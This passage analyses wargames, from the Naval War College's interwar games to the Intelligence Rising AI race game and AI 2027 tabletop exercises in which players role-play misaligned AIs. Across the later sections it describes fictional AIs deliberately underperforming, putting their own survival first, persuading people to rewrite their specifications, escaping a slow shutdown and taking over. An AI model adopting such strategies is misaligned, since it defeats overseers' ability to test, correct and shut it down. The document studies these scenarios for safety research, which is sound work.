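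Some wargames have warned of harms that didn't follow. When Japan gamed its attack on Pearl Harbor in September 1941, the attackers lost several carriers in one run, but they lost none in the real attack. Dark Winter, the smallpox game, alarmed senior officials about an attack that still hasn't happened. These warnings may have been reasonable anyway, because a real danger doesn't always come about. But any estimate of how often games are right has to count such cases along with Midway.

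Wargame warnings are easy to forget when people heed them, because there is no lost battle to make the game famous. In February 1942 Japanese naval officers gamed an attack on the British in India, which Ugaki himself favoured. The results were poor, and Hanson reports that the idea quickly faded. Two of the concerns raised were finding the enemy fleet and the danger from enemy aircraft, both of which proved fatal to the same navy at Midway.

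Secrecy distorts the sample further. Hanson chose Midway partly because armed forces guard their wargames closely and he needed a case with plenty of sources. The Newport archive is a better basis for judging wargames because it also preserves the ones nobody would retell. Even with that archive, a fair test would require someone to list each game's warnings without looking at what happened afterwards, then count how many came true.

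### Preparing judgement

Many wargamers would consider that test irrelevant. Daugherty (2026), who directs wargaming at the US Army War College, argues that the interwar games were valuable because they developed officers' judgement, whether or not they predicted the war. He recalls that, as a student, he wrote a polished analysis of a regional conflict and then used the same reasoning in a game, where it failed within minutes against another student. He admitted afterwards that he had thought he understood the problem when he wrote the analysis.

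Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, similarly calls wargames "revelatory and indicative, not predictive and prescriptive". But Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, had earlier pointed out that most games are about the future in some way, so what players learn is useful only if it matches the war they will fight. He expected veteran gamers to "cry foul". A game that gets the enemy wrong may train players' judgement badly, and Rubel warned that games can produce "valid-looking garbage".

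The best evidence for the defenders is what some of the players did later. Raymond Spruance was a cruiser specialist, not an aviator, yet he commanded carriers successfully at Midway. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman credits the games, which included many aircraft and taught officers like Spruance what aircraft could do. He contrasts this with Britain's naval college in the 1930s, where students heard one lecture on naval aviation and played a single game, and he finds the Royal Navy's wartime record in the air generally undistinguished. The comparison is suggestive, but the two navies also differed in many other ways. Spruance had both studied and taught at Newport, so he may have been unusually able to begin with.

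Logel prefers a different remark by Nimitz to the one about surprises. Days before Pearl Harbor, Nimitz told a graduating class that their education had taught them to think about problems in a similar way, to act independently and to carry out a general plan. The United States hadn't yet entered the war, so he couldn't have shaped that claim to fit how the war went.

A game can help someone find strategies without being accurate enough for forecasting, but it has to do more than give players practice in making decisions. Orange's torpedo attacks were worth knowing about once players had shown they were possible, whatever the odds that Japan would try them. Those odds mattered when the navy had to choose between spending money on faster supply ships, more destroyers or a fortified base. Playing much the same campaign year after year helped with that choice, because the college could see which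 losses recurred when the players and the plan changed.

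## Intelligence Rising: what recurred in 43 games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is probably the closest thing AI strategy has to the Naval War College's 127 games against Japan. Three facilitators ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that agreements to slow down were rare and that somebody usually broke them. In quite a few games the trailing side attacked the leader, and no team delayed deploying its final system over safety concerns. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the study, so anyone using these results has to work out how many came from the rules.

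### From free role-play to fixed rules

Shahar Avin got the idea for the game from a 2017 role-play in Oxford that "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the free-form games of the next two years, Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality.

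In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. At the end of the game, the year was 2035 and unemployment was 17.1 per cent. A universal basic income kept the public mostly content, and China planned to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

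An ending like that is hard to compare with any other, so in 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop to decide on a fixed set of teams and write rules for research. The 2020 paper describes a version for eight players. The United States and China each have a president and a defence minister, while Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of AI research. The designers had tried other actors in the free-form games and found that those who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it rarely changed the outcome. This is weak evidence for leaving them out, because the facilitator decided what an actor such as a protest movement could achieve.

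An online version followed in 2020. All 43 games in the study used it, although in some the players sat together with laptops or phones. The facilitators found that people were more creative and less likely to answer emails when they were in the same room. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022.

### How a game works

Usually 8 to 12 people play, in teams of two or three, for about four hours. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then make their moves simultaneously, and the facilitator acts as umpire.

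Each team gets two free-form policy actions a turn. The limit forces players to prioritize. For example, a US team that uses both actions to try to win an election does nothing about AI for two years.

Each team also assigns its AI researchers, or "talent", to projects on a technology tree, a chart in which earlier discoveries open up later ones. The 2020 version had so many projects that some players chose at random. The online version has only two branches, one for language and models of the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to AGI or to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together can do as much. Either counts as transformative AI, which in this game means AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

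Research earns players points as the game goes on. In the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a company that develops a general language model gains a point of talent. It can then develop a text-completion product, which adds a point to its budget, or automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. The other scores are hard power (military force) and cyber power (hacking and defence against it). Some applications also raise "concerns", such as unemployment or disinformation, that lower a shared score for global stability until somebody deals with them.

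The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to settle an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, the action succeeds a third of the time with one die and about 70 per cent with three. Teams can keep research and policy actions secret, though under the briefing's rules at least one of the two policy actions must be public.

A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A final dice roll decides whether a finished system is safe. Facilitators judged this slightly differently, and they also differed over actions such as nationalising a company.

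### A study based on recollection

The 2025 study relies mostly on the memories of three people who ran the games. Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together, for almost 200 hours of play in all. They filled in a form after only 17 of the games, describing what happened and ranking eleven themes by prominence, including espionage and military threats. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client.

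Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any of the games, led the study's structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting and combining people's judgements. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator separately listed what policymakers should know, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three facilitators then worked together to sort their answers into groups.

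Writing separate lists kept them from agreeing with whoever spoke first. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections aren't independent.

The list of recurring storylines contains 25 trends in twelve groups. The study mostly gives their frequency in phrases such as "in most games" or "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether a trend appeared in 10 games or 25. Facilitators are also more likely to remember dramatic events, such as a nuclear strike, than quiet ones, such as a treaty that held for three turns. Counts from the 17 forms would have been useful, even though the forms cover only 40 per cent of the games.

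### Theft, treaties and attacks on the leader

Teams use cyber power early in a game mainly to spy on each other. Late in the game, one bloc often leads in research while the other has more cyber power and uses it to steal that research. The companies and government on the side leading in research may anticipate this and pool their cyber power for defence, but a dice roll determines the outcome, so the theft can still succeed. If it succeeds on the last turn, the leader immediately loses its advantage. The two blocs may then attack each other or negotiate, or both may deploy.

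When more than one team deploys transformative AI, each rolls separately for safety, and the game ends badly if any roll fails. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 80 per cent with one system, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. Separate rolls may exaggerate the danger after a theft, because a stolen copy would share many of the original's flaws and the two would be more likely to be safe or unsafe together. But the thieves might copy the system without the safety work.

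This suggests that a company in the lead should invest in security well before the final stage, since its research advantage can disappear in one turn. A government that is behind could just as reasonably conclude that spending on hackers would help it more than spending on researchers.

When the United States and China agree to slow down or to develop transformative AI together, the facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the players have put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with a large research capacity defects anyway. In an example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities until all the safety research is finished, then secretly continues its capabilities work. When such deception is discovered, global stability drops sharply, and the game may end in cyber or military conflict.

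The obvious way to strengthen an AI treaty is to inspect the laboratories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see the best prospects in early recognition of the problem, years of building trust, and treaties with rigorous verification. But they say that players rarely made audits a priority, so the games showed many times that unverified treaties are weak but did little to test whether inspections would help. A useful next game would begin with an inspection scheme already in force and offer a prize to the team that evades it.

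Attacks on the leader in the race changed the facilitators' views more than any other pattern. A bloc learns, from published research or spying, that its rival is about to deploy transformative AI. It fears permanent domination, so it attacks first, usually with cyber power and sometimes with military force. In a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say that military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers and gave everyone a reason to deploy in a hurry.

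The facilitators think a treaty could remove the motive for attacking if it guaranteed that both democratic and undemocratic states would keep their autonomy whoever won the race. They acknowledge that the winner could break its promise once it had the technology, so they suggest building safeguards into the AI systems and letting the other side verify them. But that would mean showing a rival the state's most sensitive technology, which would make it easier to steal. These difficulties are a reason to study such agreements, which the facilitators call an understudied topic.

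Building up cyber power seemed to cause more trouble than building up armies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this is because rivals can see an army growing and respond early, whereas hackers work in secret. If they are right, a government that wants to deter an attack without provoking one should let others know roughly how strong its cyber forces are. This is awkward because cyber weapons often depend on surprise.

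Players also fought over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island or seized its factories, mainly to gain computing power. This set American companies back and slowed AI progress, but didn't stop it. One participant asked for better rules on computing power, and the game's designers added them.

### Nobody waited

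In almost all the games, facilitators explicitly offered deploying teams the choice of delaying for safety, but no team took it. Many players worked in AI safety or were training to. Those playing companies had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but they tended to leave safety research until the end or try to get governments to pay for it.

An invented example shows why the rules encourage this. A company's system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe now, or 90 per cent after one more turn of safety work. During that turn, a rival has a 50 per cent chance of deploying first, with a system that is also 60 per cent likely to be safe. The first safe deployment ends the race.

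If the company deploys now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 45 per cent, because half the time the rival gets there first. But the chance that the race ends safely, whoever wins, rises from 60 per cent to 75. Write v for the value the company puts on a rival's safe success, where its own success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. Waiting is better if

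0.45 + 0.30v > 0.60,

that is, if v is more than one half.

The briefing lists ways for one team to win and for everyone to lose, but no way for everyone to win. A player who takes it literally will set v at zero and deploy. With these figures, a company would wait if it thought a rival's safe success was at least slightly over half as good as its own. A treaty that protects the losers' autonomy could therefore make teams more willing to wait, as well as less likely to attack.

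The game's time limit may also explain why teams refuse to wait. Sessions last about four hours, and several teams often reach transformative AI on the final turn, so the game may end before a team that waits can build it. Real companies have no such deadline, although investors and elections can have a similar effect. Organisers could test this explanation by telling players that the game will continue for an unknown number of turns, and by adding a shared victory for a safe outcome. If teams still refused to wait, the result would be much more worrying.

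The rules also make it difficult to stop research, because the briefing requires every team to assign all its researchers every turn, although they can work on safety. Avin and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could, even after earlier advances had proved risky.

### Governments short of ideas

Players on government teams could invent any policy but struggled to think of good ones, and their actions were usually reactive. Some were still dealing with disinformation, data governance or autonomous weapons while companies were trying to automate much of the workforce or build transformative AI. Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Sometimes a government acted firmly on safety early and then lost interest.

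Free-form moves evidently don't guarantee inventive ones, which matters to anyone hoping a wargame will produce new strategies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments need outside experts early. That may be right, but the game also gives government players the harder task. A company team can make progress by choosing the next project on the technology tree, while a government team has to write a policy from scratch. The briefing allows ten minutes for the first round and about thirty for each later one. Two or three people with half an hour to decide two years of a superpower's policy will probably just react to the most recent problem.

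A change to the game in 2023 could help settle the question. The designers added a "policy tree", based on recent research, that gives governments something like the companies' list of projects. The study leaves out the games that used it. If governments did much better in those games, their earlier failures came partly from not having such a list. If companies still outpaced them, the problem would seem to lie in the race itself. The comparison would be imperfect because players in the later games also knew more about AI.

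Until then, a team playing a government would benefit from arriving with a dozen written policies, some of them drafted by people who won't be playing. The players could spend their half-hour adapting these to the situation instead of writing their first one from scratch.

### How much the rules decided

Several of the recurring patterns follow closely from the way the designers built the game or the way facilitators ruled on moves.

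| What recurred | Rule or ruling that favours it |
|---|---|
| Players accumulated power, talent and money | A lasting three-point lead in any power or in budget wins the game |
| Companies outpaced governments | The designers meant companies to race ahead unless governments acted early |
| The US rarely nationalised a company completely | Facilitators made the US team pass extra checks, standing for Congress or the courts |
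| US elections disrupted long-term strategy | The game holds a US election every two turns, and a die helps decide the result |
| Even a treaty that everyone kept ended in a gamble | Transformative AI typically needs a final safety roll |

These rules may all be reasonable. The US government probably would face a lawsuit if it tried to nationalise Microsoft. But the facilitators believed this before the games began, so seeing it happen many times shouldn't make anyone more confident of it. The same goes for the lesson that humanity is leaving its fate to a roll of the dice, because the designers wrote it into the rules.

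The game's purpose adds to this concern. CSER says the game is meant to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and to teach people the main lessons of AI governance research. A game built to teach that races are dangerous will tend to produce dangerous races. The facilitators acknowledge that, because they both designed and ran the game, they pushed its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

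Other patterns came less from the rules. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and Tencent as separate teams, and nothing required them to cooperate, yet their players spent most turns planning together at the same table. American companies were warier of their own government, often wanted something in return for their help, and more often acted without its knowledge. Secret defection is harder to classify, because the rules permit secrecy and the facilitator asks each party whether it wants to defect, but players still had to choose to do it.

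A sceptical organiser could find out more by changing one rule at a time. Removing victory through accumulated power would probably be the most informative change, since that rule rewards states for building up cyber and military strength even when they have no use for it. If players still attacked the leader without that rule, the facilitators' results would be stronger. It would also help to have an umpire who hadn't designed the game and who doubted that AI was likely to be dangerous.

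### Who played, and who played China

The players came mostly from circles already concerned about AI. Of the 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran five at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Groups whose members already knew one another arranged the rest, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, four AI companies and two insurers. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

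Expert players know which moves are possible, which makes their games more realistic. But they have also read similar things, so the 43 games aren't independent. Players were reluctant to delay deployment even though they were concerned about safety, and people less interested in safety would presumably have been even more reluctant.

Of the games played in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and none in China. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones.

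The games' portrayal of China is hard to interpret. Its government was steadier than the American one and at least as careful about safety. When China won the race, its AI system was often about as safe as anyone could make it. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that let Western states keep their autonomy.

But if these players cared about safety, it was easy for them to put it first. They had no elections to win and could count on an obedient technology company, and few of them knew enough about Chinese politics to see what might get in the way. The American officials in Schelling's games had played the Soviets as cautious people like themselves, and these players may have done something similar with China. The games are better evidence of how Western AI specialists imagine China than of how China would behave.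 Putting even one Chinese policy expert on each Chinese team would improve the games, and a session in Beijing with Chinese players on all four teams would be better still.

American politics raises the same difficulty. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements and ended badly, though players portrayed the new president in very different ways. They also say that American players found it hard to switch from one party's president to the other's. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, published in March 2025, Gruetzemacher said that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now". He may have been right, but a player who disapproves of a president is likely to portray one who makes things worse.

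Little is known about what the players learned. CSER says that the organisers survey participants before and after play, and it promised a series of academic publications. In their 2025 study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the evaluation as forthcoming, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since. Even a good survey would show only whether players had changed their minds. Testing whether they had become better strategists would require giving them an unfamiliar policy to criticise and comparing their answers with those of people who had spent the same four hours reading.

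### Beside the events of 2025 and 2026

Some patterns in the games resemble what happened after the last of the 43 was played. In the games, states often began serious negotiations only near the end. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither step is a treaty to slow AI development, so the games' prediction about secret defection has not yet been tested.

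The side that is behind in research has also reportedly been copying the leader. In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026), The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The motive matches the games, but the method differs because a company can distil a rival's model by sending it a great many questions, without breaking into a laboratory. Pooled cyber defences like those players relied on wouldn't necessarily stop this. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

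A third pattern only partly matches real events. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for government resources, while in others they refused. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that an appeals court upheld in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The facilitators' list of trends includes companies refusing but not a government punishing one for it, so the list would not have prepared a planner for the government's response.

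These resemblances are a weak test of the game. With 25 loosely worded trends and two years of news, anyone could find several matches, and the trends lack the dates or probabilities that would make them testable. Rivalry between the United States and China was also familiar when the designers wrote the rules, and they say that experts in international relations would have expected many of the trends. The game's most alarming patterns concern the last moves before somebody deploys transformative AI, and events so far provide little evidence about those.

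The designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, to get players to take rapid progress seriously rather than to forecast it. They later found the faster pace surprisingly close to reality, but it was an assumption they had built into the game, not something players discovered. Avin's survey of methods, *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, had warned that no tool could reliably predict the future of AI, and recommended role-plays to widen the range of futures people consider.

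In a fairer test, the facilitators would write down in advance what their games lead them to expect by particular dates, for example that a country will be caught breaking an AI agreement within two years of signing it. Specialists who had never seen the game would answer the same questions, and someone unconnected with either group would score both. If the facilitators did no better than the specialists, the games might still be useful for finding moves to prepare for, but they would offer no special insight into which of them will happen.

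## Games in which a person plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll settles whether a finished system is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, once proposed a role-playing game in which the players would together be an AI that secretly wants to take over the world, and the umpire would play everyone else. He hoped that a great many people would play and stop believing that anyone can simply unplug a dangerous AI. He also hoped that the games would reveal new threats and show researchers which strategies for "aligning" AI (getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend) to reject and which to improve.

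His idea led to The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop game released in 2023. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* recommends it as a fun way to think about AI safety from the point of view of a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

*Wargaming AGI Development* (2022) proposed adapting military wargames to the development of advanced AI. A reader objected that the subject was too speculative for such games to produce anything useful. The proposer agreed that the games would not predict anything, because nobody has a good model of how advanced AI will develop, but argued that they would give people concrete situations to compare their beliefs with. The games would also show how several factors interact, while most discussions take up one factor at a time.

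Kokotajlo had the more ambitious hope that games could sort good strategies from bad ones. That requires the umpire to judge fairly accurately what an AI could do to counter each strategy. Rougher rulings are enough for a game to suggest a threat worth investigating.

### A dozen players and a roll for the AI's values

The AI Futures Project later built a tabletop exercise in which one of several competing players plays the AI. More than 200 people have taken part, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a session in Montréal, outlines a recent version. The game begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs.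 They can attempt anything, but they try to act as those actors really would. An umpire called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when a result is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months.

Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), describes playing the AI in one of these games. A dozen people sat around a conference table, including a president, a chief of staff and a man who represented the entire AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The organisers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values people want. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

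Such an AI may be harder to guard against than a villain. It has no reason to oppose anyone until somebody wants to replace it. If the company plans to judge it by its everyday work, its best strategy is to be as helpful as it can until replacing it is no longer practical, so that work will look excellent. The company could respond by testing the AI early, in situations where doing the right thing would mean its own end, although an AI that recognised the test could still pass it.

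The other players don't know what the AI player rolled, so they can mistake a well-meaning AI for a hostile one, or the reverse. In one game the Western AI was well-meaning, but whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The other players were horrified and took it for an enemy. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to give the world a smooth transition.

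The dice add variety, but they make it harder to judge a plan by its result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, played OpenAI's chief executive in a game at a conference in November 2024. In *AI #92* he reports that the humans got a good ending, but only because the dice had given the AI almost ideal values. The players had agreed on a pause by then, but he thought it was too loose to have stopped a misaligned AI.

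When dice decide the AI's values, the result of a game can mislead organisers about whether a plan works. Suppose the dice make the AI misaligned two times in three, and people do well if it is aligned and lose if it isn't, whatever their plan. A useless plan will then appear to work in one game out of three. If organisers try two such plans in one game each, the dice alone will give them different results 44 per cent of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). An organiser who wants to test a plan should therefore choose the AI's values beforehand, make them bad enough for the plan to matter, and tell only the AI player what they are.

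### What the games gave AI 2027

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. In the published version, an American company automates programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, about a year later. China steals a copy of the company's AI along the way. After signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months, and the American AI turns out to be aligned.

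A written scenario has to settle on one set of goals for the AI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, recalls in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team gave the goals it chose perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Games can cover more possibilities, and players sometimes take the story in a direction the scenario doesn't. In AI 2027's racing ending, the AI designs successors that share its goals, but in one exercise the AIs, all misaligned, refused to build anything much smarter than themselves because they doubted they could control it.

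That refusal suggests a strategy for the human side, because a misaligned AI that can't yet align its own successor might have a reason to support a pause. But people who discussed the game pointed out that the AI might fear that a rival company's AI would go ahead anyway, the same fear that keeps its makers racing. A slightly smarter AI might also work out how to align its successor and lose its reason to wait.

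The games are weaker evidence about moves that nobody made. When a reader suggested several strategies that AI 2027 had left out, a member of the team agreed that they were plausible but said that none had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. If a move is absent from 25 independent games, it could still occur in up to 11 per cent of such games, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies to human players, and an AI with more foresight might choose the move every time.

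AI 2027 now shapes the exercises in turn. The AI in Adler's game improved at the pace the scenario forecasts, and Ω Labs recommends the scenario as background reading. A game that ends much as AI 2027 does therefore gives the forecast little extra support. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement, played in Warsaw in September 2025. The game ended in escalation between the United States and China, as an earlier run had. The two countries may really be that likely to clash, or the clash may come from the exercise both games were based on.

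### A pause led by Washington and a pause led by Beijing

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two versions of the exercise, which differ in which government wants to stop AI development. The earlier one resembled "Plan A", a policy for delaying superintelligence that the AI Futures Project has since published. In that game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than Kwa expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

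In the later game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It regarded human extinction and American dominance as equally unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore gain from almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future, so it was willing to work with an American proposal. When China proposed the pause, it had nothing to offer a leading country that wasn't worried. Even if China did better safety work and spent everything it had on catching up in computing power, it could still be in a difficult position. Even partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United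 States by backing China's counterproposal.

Kokotajlo replied that China could have played more boldly, and he would like to see another attempt in which it pushes hard for a deal from the beginning. The game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, though, which leaves China little time for diplomacy. A rerun could begin two years earlier and give the Chinese team something the Americans want, such as a large share of some essential material.

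Two games with different players and possibly different AI values can't establish that only the United States can lead a pause. Kwa's bargaining argument is more useful than the two results, because a specialist on China can examine it without playing. The easy win in the Plan A game also depended on the assumption that a government would be willing and able to lead a long pause, which is hard to defend. While writing AI 2027, Lifland and his colleagues tried for some time to produce a good ending that would still work if aligning AI took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic.

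### How the AIs won

In Kwa's later game, the AIs could use persuasion to get around a safeguard many people would try, which is making an AI obey a written specification of how it should behave. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone who matters needs an AI adviser to keep up with rivals who have one. The advisers influence the people they advise, who may then rewrite the specification to suit the AI's values. An AI can therefore become dangerous while obeying its specification throughout, because the specification itself has changed. Kwa concluded that this kind of takeover could happen early, when an AI is very good but not yet superhuman at persuasion.

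He isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. As a precaution, he suggests designing AIs to avoid unduly influencing their users. A company could also require approval for every change to its AI's specification from people who haven't discussed the change with the AI. This would slow the company down, and competitors might not adopt the same rule.

Limiting persuasion may not be enough, though. In Mowshowitz's game, everyone drifted towards letting the AIs make the decisions, and he thinks this would happen without any manipulation, as long as the AIs seemed helpful and aligned. Each player expects the others to delegate and expects to lose by holding back. Preventing this would take an agreement among the rivals, which is much harder to get than a rule inside one company. Mowshowitz's team also tried to tell the president about its worries over alignment, but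 she was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

The AIs in Kwa's game also took advantage of any conflict between people. They partly followed OpenAI's published specification, which they read as putting principles such as human rights first and the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to an AI) second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. AIs with different prompts also often came into conflict with one another. A company might prevent some of this by deciding in advance who may change the prompt and requiring several of those people to agree.

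That safeguard would also make it harder for a human to seize power through the AI. In episode #39 of the podcast *Win-Win*, Kokotajlo discusses why so many of the wargames end with one person taking over the world. A defence that only keeps humans in control would not stop such a person.

In the later game, the AI sought power while keeping to certain ethical limits. The companies tested it mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which those limits already ruled out, so it could pass without pretending. Better tests would look for attempts to gain power or influence. Kwa knows of no good ones, because it is difficult to build a test environment in which an AI could realistically pursue either, and he isn't sure what to do about that. A company could instead track how many important decisions depend on the AI's advice, but that number would also rise if the AI were simply useful.

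During the game, one attempt to change the balance by force used non-nuclear missiles against data centres and destroyed much of the world's computing power. This immediately made Taiwan more important, because it is the largest source of new chips. To take invented figures, suppose the world's chips equal 40 months of Taiwan's output, so that one more month adds 2.5 per cent. If missiles destroy three quarters of the chips, the rest equal 10 months of output, and one more month adds 10 per cent. Anyone planning such a strike would also need a plan for Taiwan's factories. Kwa points out that a new type of AI that needed a new type of chip could have a similar effect without an attack.

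A reader of Kwa's account expected a more fragmented world, in which thousands or millions of AIs pursue separate goals that mostly come from their prompts. A participant answered that the game had many small factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. OpenAI's AIs alone made up about a fifth of all AIs at the start and slightly over half at one point. Treating the smaller factions as a nuisance made the game playable. It also made the result depend on a forecast about how concentrated computing power would be, and a game with a more even distribution might have gone differently.

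### An opponent smarter than its player

Adler writes that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence could devise. If the AI player loses, that is therefore even weaker evidence that the human side's plan would work than if a player representing a human adversary had lost. But if the AI player wins with moves an ordinary person could think of and carry out, a more capable AI could presumably win too, and the human side has a weakness to fix. The rush to delegate and the struggle over the system prompt are useful findings because neither required a superhuman opponent.

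The umpire can make up for the player's limits by granting the AI a success that the player can't explain. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, based on AI 2027, that ended this way. The AI openly went rogue. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials, had every server in the world unplugged, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers. The humans lost because most of the players agreed at the end that this AI would outwit everyone, perhaps by hacking, by manipulating people, or by some method they would never think of.

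One lesson from that defeat is that governments could prepare a faster shutdown, since an AI escaped because the shutdown was slow. The players had also switched off every other AI, including any that could have helped them find the escaped one. Keeping some running might have helped, but it could mean handing power to one set of AIs to defeat another.

The humans can't use the rest of the defeat to improve their plan, because nobody has described the method that beat it. Any plan would fail against an opponent entitled to such a method. The ruling may be right, since a superintelligence might well find something that no player could, but it came from beliefs about superintelligence that the players could have stated without playing. An umpire could instead make the AI player name the person, institution or system the AI would exploit, and then grant only the skill needed to succeed, so that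 the humans would at least know what to protect.

Organisers can also write a capability sheet, a list of what the AI can do at each date. This applies the same assumptions to every move and lets players dispute them before the game, though the assumptions may still decide who wins. Mowshowitz found that his game depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrived. At the same conference, he argued with people who have thought about AI for years and believe that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit, a view he finds absurd. Organisers have to choose one assumption for each sheet, but they could play the game twice, once with an AI that persuades no better than a talented human and once with a far more persuasive one. A plan that works only in the first game depends on AI not becoming far more persuasive than people, which nobody can yet forecast.

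Expert advisers can also strengthen the AI player. A computer security specialist could say which systems an AI could realistically enter, and a former diplomat could say which offer a frightened government would accept. They would notice many moves that a single player would miss. Their advice is limited to what human experts know, however, and depends on which experts the organisers choose. If all of them think a misaligned AI would win easily, they will tend to suggest moves that make it win.

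Kokotajlo's original proposal had two cleverer devices. The AI's players could stop the clock at any time and talk for as long as they wanted, to represent an AI that thinks much faster than people. They could also earn tokens that let them take back a move that failed, as if the AI had foreseen the failure. Tokens give ordinary people some of the benefit of superior judgement while still making them describe every move. But the organisers have to decide how many tokens to give out, and therefore how well an AI could predict events. Some events, such as a quarrel between two exhausted ministers, may be hard for any mind to predict.

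In the same proposal, Kokotajlo also described a variant of the video game StarCraft that would need none of this pretence. A player could build a supercomputer that brings a new, more skilled player into the match. The newcomer might secretly be on the builder's side or might win only if everyone else lost, and building research centres would improve the odds of getting a loyal one. The builder could lend the newcomer troops while keeping tanks around the supercomputer, ready to destroy it if the newcomer showed any sign of betrayal. The newcomer would then look for a way out that the builder hadn't foreseen.

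The gap in skill would be real, so no umpire would have to guess what a better mind might do. Over hundreds of matches, organisers could measure how often each precaution failed and how quickly failures increased as the gap widened. However, a stronger StarCraft player only makes better use of the same moves, while people who worry about superintelligence mostly fear moves that nobody has anticipated. The results would therefore be better evidence about guarding a stronger player in general than about any particular policy for AI.

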